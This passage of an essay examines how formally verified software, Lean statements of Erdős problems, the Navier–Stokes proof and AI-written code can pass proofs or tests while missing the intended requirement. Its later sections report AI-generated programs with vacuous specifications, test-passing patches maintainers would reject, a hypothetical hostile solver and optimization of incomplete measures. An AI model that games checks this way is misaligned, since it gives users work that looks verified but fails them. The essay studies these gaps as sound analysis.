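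The runtime reserves 24 + n bytes to store n bytes of data, but its 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If a file header gives a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the program starts reading a file into them with no effective limit. A 156-byte file can trigger the error. Claude also found that a false size in a header could crash lean-zip by making it request more memory than the machine had. This second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, and nobody had proved anything about that part.

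The article's title is somewhat unfair to Lean, since both bugs lay outside what the proofs covered. But a user who hears that a compression program is "proved correct" will probably assume it can open a damaged archive safely.

Verdi had a bug of this kind in code that the proof did cover, because the model put no limit on memory. A function generated from verified source code called itself once for each missing request, and each call used some memory. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. Wayne gives an older example, binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking in the middle. People had proved it correct on paper for whole numbers of any size. In many programming languages, though, adding two large list positions to find the middle gives a number too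 large for the machine to store, so the result is wrong.

Every proof about software has limits, and its authors can at least tell users what they are. The seL4 team publishes the assumptions behind its proofs, including that the hardware works as described and that the start-up code is correct. Someone planning to use seL4 in a medical device can read the list and decide which assumptions to test. The leftpad proofs were just as open, in a sense, since anyone could read the theorem, but most people who use a padding program would not think to look for one.

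### Which errors remain after a proof

Proof removes many errors. In 2011 a team that included Regehr tested eleven compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Fonseca and colleagues report that the team found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in the unverified parts of CompCert that Paulson mentioned. Goldweber and colleagues attribute two of the 11 to a specification that left too much open. Fonseca and colleagues also looked at one year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems. All four had protocol bugs, twelve in total, while the three verified systems had none. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users to find their bugs.

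Their explanation is that a verified component can fail only if somebody makes two matching mistakes, one in the code and one in the specification or the tools. If each kind of mistake independently affects one function in a hundred, both will affect only one function in ten thousand, and even then they may not match. In Notional's case they did match, because the contract counted a deposit twice and the check for double counting didn't work.

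But the two mistakes are not always independent. Balancer's programmers thought the rounding was too small to matter. Certora's proofs used a simplified version of the pool's arithmetic, and Certora later acknowledged that this can hide small rounding errors that accumulate. Both decisions probably came from the same reasonable belief about rounding. A proof offers much less protection when the people who write the specification share the programmers' misconceptions.

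The errors that remain after verification are mostly in areas where software already had problems. In 1993 Robyn Lutz, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, analysed 387 software errors that testers had found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that affected safety came most often from requirements that didn't match what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Nobody had proved that software correct, but a proof would have left most of these safety errors in place while removing some of the others.

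These cases can't show how often a verified program has a faulty specification. Even the share of errors that come from specifications varies from one field to another. Certora, which sells verification, calls inadequate specifications the most common reason that verified code still contains errors, but it gives no figures. In Fonseca and colleagues' study, they account for only two of 16 bugs. Both may be right. Certora works on smart contracts, which run on a simple virtual machine with well-defined rules and never deal directly with a disk or a network. That leaves few chances for the kind of false assumption that caused bugs in Verdi and Chapar, so specification errors make up a larger share of those that remain.

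The reported errors are the ones that somebody had a reason to look for. A flaw in a smart contract can earn a thief millions, or an honest hacker a $1 million reward. Amazon's faulty specifications did no visible harm because the code was correct, and they were found only because a university team spent a year on them. Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification errors across six verified systems, but neither they nor Fonseca and colleagues chose their systems at random. Estimating the rate of specification errors would require a random sample of verified programs and a careful comparison of each specification with what the program's users wanted. People would also have to agree on what counts as an error, and IronFleet's developers and critics could not agree about one clause.

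## Mathematical proofs that answered a different question

It should be easiest to specify exactly what one wants in mathematics, because mathematicians try to state their questions precisely and a theorem about whole numbers doesn't depend on hardware or the physical world. Researchers have also counted errors more carefully in mathematics than in software, partly because AI systems have attempted hundreds of open problems at once and people then had to sort the answers.

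Many of these problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left more than a thousand questions scattered through his papers. Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

### Seven hundred open problems

In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team gave 700 of the open Erdős problems to Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose rather than Lean, and its own checking step rejected all but 212. Feng, Trinh and colleagues report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) that mathematicians who read those 212 found 137 fundamentally flawed, judged 63 technically correct and reached no clear verdict on 12. Only 13 of the 63 answered the problem Erdős had intended, and nine of those 13 problems already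 had solutions in the literature.

The other 50, almost four-fifths of the correct answers, were valid proofs of something else, mostly because technical terms had more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's website explains its conventions, but the team had not given Aletheia that explanation. "Convolution", for example, combines two sequences f and g by adding up products f(a)g(b). In additive convolution, the sum for 6 covers pairs with a + b = 6, such as 2 and 4, while in Dirichlet convolution it covers pairs with ab = 6, such as 2 and 3. Both are standard, and a problem that is hard with one may be easy with the other.

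In other cases the website had copied a problem wrongly, or Erdős himself had left something out. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as worded, and the problem in that form was not trivial. The website had copied the wording accurately from one of Erdős's papers, and the team learned only after consulting outside experts that his wording was flawed.

The four-fifths figure makes the problem statements look worse than they are. The 50 unintended answers came from 700 problems, or about 7 percent. But a misreading often makes a hard question easy, and a solver that fails at most hard questions will succeed mainly at the easy ones. Suppose that exactly 50 of the 700 problems had an easy misreading and that Aletheia answered the misreading every time. It then solved 13 of the other 650, or 2 percent. A solver that could do half of those 650 would return 325 intended answers and the same 50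 unintended ones, so the unintended share would fall to 13 percent even though the problem statements were no better.

Feng and colleagues add that formal verification would not have helped. A Lean statement fixes one meaning of "convolution", but the person who writes the statement has to pick the right one.

### Errors in formal statements

Google DeepMind also maintains Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the collection, uses the term *misformalization* for a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one. It sorts these errors into three levels according to where they begin:

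- **Translation:** the informal statement is accurate and explicit, but the person who put it into Lean wrote something different.
- **Underspecified:** the informal statement is accurate but leaves out details that a specialist would fill in.
- **Source:** the informal statement itself isn't what its author meant.

Contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations, which the paper divides into six types.

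| Level | Type | Corrected | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | 3.1% | Brackets in the wrong place |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | 35.4% | Overlooking that Lean's natural numbers include 0 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | 48.1% | Dropping a condition that the source states |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 | 7.9% | The source means "for all large enough N" but leaves it unsaid |
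| Source | Reporting | 15 | 5.2% | A later paper drops "at most" from a condition |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 | 0.3% | The published question has a trivial answer |

Translation accounts for 252 of the 291, or 87 percent. Many of the semantic errors occur because Lean represents familiar things in slightly unexpected ways. One contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 1, and required every coefficient to be odd. In Lean, that polynomial also has a coefficient for x³ and every higher power, and these are all 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true.

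Like the software bugs, the 291 corrections cover only errors that somebody noticed. An audit of 100 statements from the first fixed release gives a better idea of the error rate, because the maintainers drew them at random from everything except the open problems. At least 14 were unfaithful. Seven of these differed slightly in meaning from the intended problems but were still valid and at least as hard, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, so a solver could prove them without proving the real theorem.

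A false acceptance was therefore possible in about 3 percent of the sample, even though the collection requires a human reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics. The figure for research problems may well be higher, because half of the sample consisted of textbook problems, background facts and small test statements, which are generally easier to state correctly. The maintainers also look for errors by proving simple facts about their definitions and running automatic provers on the statements.

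### Two faulty statements in detail

Erdős offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof of what is now problem 707. It concerns *Sidon sets*, sets of whole numbers in which no difference occurs twice. The set {1, 2, 3} isn't one, because 2 − 1 = 3 − 2. In a *perfect difference set modulo v*, the numbers sit on a clock face with v hours, and each difference from 1 to v − 1 occurs exactly once. On a clock with seven hours, {1, 2, 4} works because the differences are 1, 2 and 3 in one direction and 6, 5 and 4 in the other. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set is part of a perfect difference set for some v.

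The conjecture is false. Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, showed that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is not part of any finite perfect difference set. They then discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, almost thirty years before Erdős posed the question. They wondered whether Hall's argument had a hidden flaw, so they had ChatGPT write a Lean proof of more than 6,000 lines.

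Formal Conjectures already had a Lean statement of the version they wanted, in which v can be any size, but it accidentally allowed v = 0. Two numbers are equal modulo v if their difference is a multiple of v. The only multiple of 0 is 0, so modulo 0 every number is equal only to itself, as in ordinary arithmetic. A perfect difference set modulo 0 is therefore an infinite set in which every positive whole number is the difference between exactly one pair of members.

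Anyone can extend Alexeev and Mixon's counterexample, {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}, to such a set. The differences in the counterexample are 1 to 7, 9, 11 and 12, so the smallest one missing is 8. Adding 30 and 38 to the set gives a difference of 8, and the other new differences are all distinct and lie between 17 and 37. The next one missing is 10, which we can get by adding two large enough numbers that differ by 10. Repeating this forever produces every positive integer as a difference exactly once.

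The Lean statement was therefore true, although the conjecture it was supposed to express is false. A solver that found the easy case could have returned a valid proof of the Lean statement, which would have seemed to show that Erdős was right. Alexeev and Mixon added the condition v ≠ 0 and carefully compared the result with what they believed they were proving.

A missing restriction made Erdős 124 easy. The problem covers any list of bases d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 add up to exactly 1. Their powers form three lists, which are 1, 3, 9, 27, ...; 1, 4, 16, 64, ...; and 1, 7, 49, 343, .... The question is whether every large enough number is a sum of such powers, with each power in each list used at most once.

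Alexeev gave the Lean statement to Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, and Aristotle proved it. A short argument is enough to prove it. In order, the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. The three 1s give every total up to 3. Adding the 3 extends this to 6, the 4 to 10, and the 7 to 17. A gap can appear only if the next power, x, exceeds the sum of the earlier powers by more than 1. But for each base d, the powers below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so together they add up to at least (x − 1)(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = x − 1, and no gap can appear.

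This argument works only with the 1s. A harder version of the question excludes them by allowing only powers from some higher exponent upwards, and it requires that the bases have no common factor. No sum then equals 1 or 2, and the solver has to show that the gaps eventually stop. If all the bases were even, the gaps would never stop, because no odd number could be a sum.

The Lean statement of problem 124 had a second fault. According to *Formal Conjectures*, it originally included an unintended extra hypothesis. An extra hypothesis can weaken a theorem by limiting it to cases where the hypothesis holds. This one did no harm because Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

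### When the intended question is unclear

For problems 707 and 124, people could compare the statement with a clearer version of the question. Erdős 728 was harder because the published question was itself wrong. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. The version first listed on the website required a and b to be larger than some fraction ε of n, and the gap to exceed C log n for a given constant C.

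That version is trivial for any ε below 1. If a and b both equal n, both products equal n!·n!, so the first divides the second, and the gap is n, which exceeds C log n for large enough n. Erdős and his co-authors almost certainly meant something else, but Erdős had died and could not be asked what.

Other people had to reconstruct the question. The corrected Lean statement requires ε to be small and the gap to lie between C log n and some larger multiple C′ log n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) mentions that requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n would also exclude the easy answers. Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to obtain a Lean proof that satisfies both sets of conditions. It shows that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, infinitely many solutions have a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n and a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

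A theorem that answers several plausible readings of a question is less likely to miss the intended one. But the mathematician Terence Tao observed that the same method produces gaps of up to about exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c, which eventually exceeds every multiple of log n. If Erdős wanted to know how large the gap can get, rather than whether it can exceed C log n, the theorem answers only part of his question.

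Sometimes the answer to a question depends on how it is read. Another DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures and settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. Two others remain open because the system settled only some of the parts or a variant.

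The remaining one, problem 741, depends on the meaning of "density", roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets, this share settles on a fixed value as one counts higher. For others it keeps rising and falling, and mathematicians call its highest long-run level the upper density and its lowest the lower density. AlphaProof Nexus disproved part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the version for lower density is still open. The website now marks the problem as solved.

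Four out of seven is much better than Aletheia's 13 out of 63, although the two studies counted different things. People had already written and reviewed the Lean statements, which probably explains part of the difference. When Adamczewski and Bloom had to choose one question from an ambiguous problem for their own test of AI systems, Bloom picked the one closest to the problem's spirit, which was usually the hardest. This rule makes a trivial answer less likely, but it relies on an expert's judgment of what Erdős cared about.

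### The Navier–Stokes prize problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity, or internal friction, and f an external force, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and ∇ · u = 0.

In the first Navier–Stokes equation, friction, pressure and the external force together determine how the fluid accelerates. The second requires the fluid to be incompressible. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, reaching infinite speed somewhere after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem statement, which lists four alternatives and requires a proof of any one of them.

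| Claim | Fluid filling all of space | Flow that repeats in every direction, like a tiled pattern |
|---|---|---|
| With no external force, every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever | A | B |
| For some smooth starting flow and some smooth external force, no smooth solution lasts forever | C | D |

A and C could both have been true, because the exact opposite of A is a breakdown with no force. A proof of C could therefore qualify for the prize without showing what happens to a fluid with no force acting on it.

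OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof of this kind on 8 September, with a Lean version. The proof establishes statements C and D of the official problem, using a vortex that shrinks towards a point while a smooth external force acts on it. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem and found the solution in 88 hours.

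Many specialists had wanted a breakdown without a force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the force a loophole and quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who thought the prize problem was settled but the main problem was not. The force is unlike anything in nature and was chosen only to make the flow break down. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could not work without it. Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the approach that led to the result, defended including a force, arguing that every known fluid is subject to one.

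Allowing a force doesn't make the problem trivial, because the official statement requires the force to stay smooth. Anyone can choose a flow that breaks down and solve the first equation for the force f, but that force will usually become infinite when the flow does. In OpenAI's solution, the other terms of the equation grow without limit but cancel closely enough to leave a smooth force, and finding a flow that does this was the hard part.

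The case that OpenAI met the official statement as written is very strong. Fefferman's text sets the force to zero in A and B and allows one in C and D, so the difference is plain and unlikely to be a slip. OpenAI took the Lean statement from Formal Conjectures and changed only technical details such as notation, so people outside the company had fixed the target before the proof existed. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as apparently settled and contained no objection to the force. Calling the force a loophole is a fair criticism of the question the institute asked in 2000, which was broader than the one most specialists were working on, but not of the proof.

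OpenAI published a written paper alongside the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the paper and the code give different arguments in places. In one step, OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five and so proves a weaker bound. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean proof doesn't show OpenAI's paper to be right, but they don't say that the paper is wrong.

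They demonstrate the problem with a much smaller theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem now has a valid proof, but the written argument is still wrong. For OpenAI's result, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and the company says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

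The problem without a force stayed open for only another ten weeks. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a proof that a smooth flow can break down with no external force. They made heavy use of AI and included a Lean version of the proof. Tao (2026) outlines the method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to construct an approximate flow that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. Tao considers the general strategy clear but says the paper still needs a professional write-up.

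The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize and is in no hurry to decide. OpenAI has said it won't seek the prize. The rules for assigning credit date from a time when formal proof checking was much less developed, but the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, says the principles behind them still apply: a solution has to be correct, and it has to gain the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. A Lean proof can meet the first condition within hours, but the second depends on mathematicians working through the argument until they understand why it is true.

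## AI-written code that passes its proofs or tests but misses the requirement

People outside OpenAI wrote the formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem before the company's models produced a proof. Someone who asks an AI system for a verified program usually has no formal specification to give it. They describe what they want in ordinary English, and the model writes the specification, the program and the proof.

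The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. But Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Type-checking* that no tool can definitively determine whether a specification captures what the user meant. Kleppmann expects that making sure it does will become the hard part.

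### When one model writes both

Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 3, 1, 3, the program might keep one copy of each number and return 3, 1, or drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1. If the user wants the first behavior but the model writes the specification and the program for the second, the proof that the program meets the specification will be valid even though the program is not what the user wanted.

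Verified software gets much of its protection because mistakes in the code and the specification rarely match. When one model writes both from a single reading of the request, any misreading ends up in both, so the proof can catch programming errors but not the misreading. If someone else wrote the specification and read the request correctly, the proof would fail and expose the misunderstanding. Having separate copies of the same model write the code and the specification helps only if the copies misread different requests, and they probably often misread the same ones.

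One remedy is to take the check from a source other than the specification. In *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026), a model writes a specification after a developer at Meta finishes a programming session with an AI assistant. A second model then rebuilds the program from the specification alone. The conditions for judging the rebuilt program come from the original conversation, the code and the developer's summary, because taking them from the specification would make the validation circular. But the method also treats the original code as a reference, so if the assistant misunderstood the developer and the developer didn't notice, a faithful specification will preserve the misunderstanding.

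Writing a specification can still expose mistakes in existing code. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, asked a model to describe some of the company's software in Lean. With a couple of short prompts, he got 16 sets of corrections for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but say such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

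### Three measures of a verified program

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much has been proved about an AI-written program when it passes verification. They used Dafny, a language in which programmers write conditions alongside the code and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. A condition on the result is called a *postcondition*. Many evaluations report only how often the verifier accepts a program. Vempaty and colleagues also ask whether the proof is bound to the specification, meaning that at least one postcondition refers to a definition in the specification, and whether the specification is faithful to the requirement.

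One example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. The specification defines a correct answer in MaxCorrect. If the program has no postcondition, the verifier never uses MaxCorrect and may accept the program after confirming only that it finishes and avoids certain errors. Adding a postcondition that refers to MaxCorrect binds the proof to the specification. But if MaxCorrect allows any number that isn't negative, the verifier still accepts a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, when the correct answer is 7.

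Vempaty and colleagues first rebuilt a pipeline that Yue Li and two colleagues had published in 2025. In the rebuilt version, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a translator turns it into Python. They ran it ten times on every problem in three collections of programming exercises.

| Collection | Attempts | Accepted by the verifier | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs bound to a specification | Attempts that passed the tests |
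|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 92.6% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 55.2% |

Vempaty and colleagues object to using the acceptance rate alone to describe the results of Li's pipeline. They don't call the low figures a defect in the pipeline, because it was not designed to bind its proofs to a specification. The example in its prompt has no postcondition, only test cases that Dafny assumes true during verification and checks when the program runs. The model's programs had the same form.

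An unbound proof can still have substance. A program that doubles a number x might have the postcondition "the result equals 2 × x", which is complete without referring to any other definition. The binding check would reject that postcondition, but it would accept one that refers to a definition true of every answer. So the 1.9% figure doesn't measure the share of HumanEval proofs that had substance.

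The share of accepted programs with any postcondition is a better guide. Nearly 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs had none, so the proofs did not establish that they returned the right answers. Most of them passed HumanEval's basic tests, but verification contributed little to that. On LiveCodeBench, the verifier accepted 92.2% of attempts, but only 55.2% passed the tests.

Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline, VCG, rejects any program whose proof isn't bound or that gives wrong answers to the examples in the problem description. It divides the work among seven agents that all use the same Claude model, including one that writes the specification, one that writes the program and one that works on the proof. Vempaty and colleagues ran Rust translations of the finished programs on tests that the agents had not seen. In one collection, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed.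 In another, VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed.

Some of those failures may have other causes, such as a mistranslation to Rust, a faulty test or a timeout. Vempaty and colleagues treat the failure rate only as a proxy for unfaithful specifications. The rate can also be too low, because a correct program passes its tests even if its specification would have allowed a wrong one. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed, only 535 also passed further checks on the specification itself, including one that runs the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. This suggests that weak specifications were much more common than wrong programs, though some specifications may have failed because they differed harmlessly from the benchmark's own.

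These results don't show how much harm comes from having one model write everything. All the main experiments used one model family, and Vempaty and colleagues did not compare its specifications with ones that people or a different model wrote for the same problems.

A specification can also go wrong in its *precondition*, which states the inputs that the program has to handle. If P is the precondition, Q the postcondition and C the program, a proof of correctness establishes that

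P(x) ⇒ Q(x, C(x)) for every input x.

Nair and colleagues wrote a specification whose postcondition accepted every right output in their tests and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle. A program can do anything with those inputs and still meet the specification. They built this example deliberately, so it shows that testing only the postcondition can miss the fault, but it doesn't show how often models make it. The binding check in VCG would also miss it, since it tests only postconditions.

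### Patches that pass a project's tests

Test suites leave a similar gap, even when people wrote the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared the patches (proposed code changes) that pass a software project's tests with those its maintainers would accept. Maintainers "merge" a patch when they add it to the project.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent did not see the tests the developers had written for their own solutions, and it passed all of them in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none could be merged without further work.

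Four of those 15 patches passed the tests, but one of the four did not do its task correctly. All four came with too few tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other faults, such as code that was hard to maintain. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch fit to merge, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a whole task. Four patches are too few to estimate a general rate, and the reviewers did not maintain either project.

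METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used real maintainers and many more patches. Its tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests for each. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the problems. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged months or years earlier, and accepted 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. On that scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

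The maintainers refused some patches for poor code quality, others because they broke another part of the project, and others because they did not fix the reported problem. Patches in the last two groups are false acceptances on almost any view of what the maintainers wanted. Whether a patch refused for quality is also a false acceptance depends more on who needs it. A maintainer who has to work with the code for years has good reason to refuse a patch that is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions, while someone who needs a single quick repair may be happy with it. False rejections seem to have been rarer. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 of the problems and found a valid patch for only one of those problems.

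The tests covered less than the maintainers cared about. People had written them, so a misunderstanding shared by the solver and the test author can't explain most of this gap. METR does not conclude that AI models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models or better instructions might close much of the gap.

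### Proofs that 123 libraries do not crash

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem tried to prove security properties of programs, a much narrower goal than proving the programs correct. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs of such properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. All of them belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for bugs with *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash.

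Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and then wrote the proofs, which run to 180 million lines according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The proof checker Rocq accepted the proofs, which cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proved property is that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code to be checked as the program runs.

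RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports the limits Anthropic gives for the proofs. The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time and include all their library code in a single file. They concern machine code for RISC-V processors and a model of the Linux operating system. Most phones and servers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. Anthropic also stresses that verified software can still have bugs, since each proof covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions it describes. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could meet the specification.

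Claude wrote both the specifications and the proofs here, as it did in VCG, but it had much less room to misread the requirement. Almost everyone who uses an image library wants it not to corrupt memory, and Claude did not have to work out what a correct picture looks like. Reviewers can also examine the same property and model of the computer for many libraries at once.

The property matters because attackers often break into computers through memory errors. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that a program that writes too much into memory can overwrite other data, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Fuzz tests find many such errors, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 16-byte inputs, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. A proof covers all of them and every longer input up to the limit.

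The work also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Another could make a program write outside its allotted memory while decompressing a file. Claude fixed the bugs it found and proved the property for the fixed code, so those proofs don't protect users who still have the old version.

Anthropic was similarly open about FlashProve, a system it built with several partners to prove that a particular AI model produced a particular reply. It consists of a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team does not promise that the three agree, and someone has to read the Lean statements to check. The release includes a visual guide to help with this.

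A proof that a program won't crash doesn't address *logic bugs*, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. To test how well AI can find them, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 old source code from four programs, which contained 21 known logic bugs in total. In one method, the model tried to prove informally that the code was correct and looked for places where the proof failed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that this method found eight of the 21 bugs when the model had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers told it which rule the code broke. An ordinary code review by the model found 11 and 20, respectively.

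Naming the broken rule strongly hints at where to look, so some of the improvement comes from a narrower search. Models are also getting better at inferring the rules. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by code review without being told any of the rules, although it may have remembered some of the bugs from its training. It found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised when asked about them without the code.

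## How a solver's choice among accepted answers turns gaps into failures

The number of VCG's verified programs that failed their tests depended on the solver as well as the specifications. Many different programs would have met each specification, and another solver might have returned better or worse ones. In general, the risk depends on how many of the accepted answers miss the real goal and how the solver chooses among them.

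### Three solvers

Suppose 10,000 timetables pass the registrar's check, but 200 of them aren't what she wanted because they include an upstairs class for the student in the wheelchair. A solver that picks an accepted timetable at random returns a bad one 2% of the time.

A second solver returns the cheapest accepted timetable. If cost is unrelated to stairs, this solver also fails 2% of the time. But suppose the bad timetables' costs fall at random between $1,000 and $2,000, and the good ones' between $1,010 and $2,010, because a room the student can reach costs $10 more. Any bad timetable under $1,010 is cheaper than every good one. Each bad timetable has a 1 in 100 chance of being that cheap, so the chance that at least one of the 200 is that cheap is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰. The $10 difference therefore raises the failure rate from 2% to about 87%.

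The third solver comes from the rival college and wants the registrar to fail. It returns a bad timetable whenever it can find one.

| Bad timetables among the 10,000 accepted | Random solver fails | Cheapest-answer solver fails | Hostile solver fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 87% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 2% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a random solver, the risk depends only on the share of accepted answers that are bad. With the second solver, it depends more on whether the bad answers are easier to find than the good ones, and with a hostile solver, it depends only on whether any bad answers exist. If the registrar removes 198 of the 200 bad timetables, she is much safer with the first two solvers but no safer with the hostile one.

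Most real solvers probably resemble the second, though they may be saving effort or computing time instead of money. Meeting an unwritten requirement usually takes some work, so answers that ignore it tend to take less. Aletheia's easy misreadings of Erdős problems fit this pattern. The second solver can also do better than the random one, as it would if ground-floor rooms were cheaper. A hostile solver has to know which answers are bad and find one, which may be hard if only two exist.

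### Optimizing an incomplete measure

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when an AI system optimizes a measure that leaves out some of what a person cares about. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each thing the person values, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. The model represents limited resources by requiring a function C, which also rises with each number, to stay at or below zero. Each number has a lowest possible value. The system receives a measure that depends on fewer than L of the numbers, and it pushes that measure as high as the resources allow.

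The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (a), engagement quality (b), content diversity (c) and community well-being (d). Utility is a + b + c + d, and the resource limit is a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100. Advertising revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure, so the system maximizes a + b.

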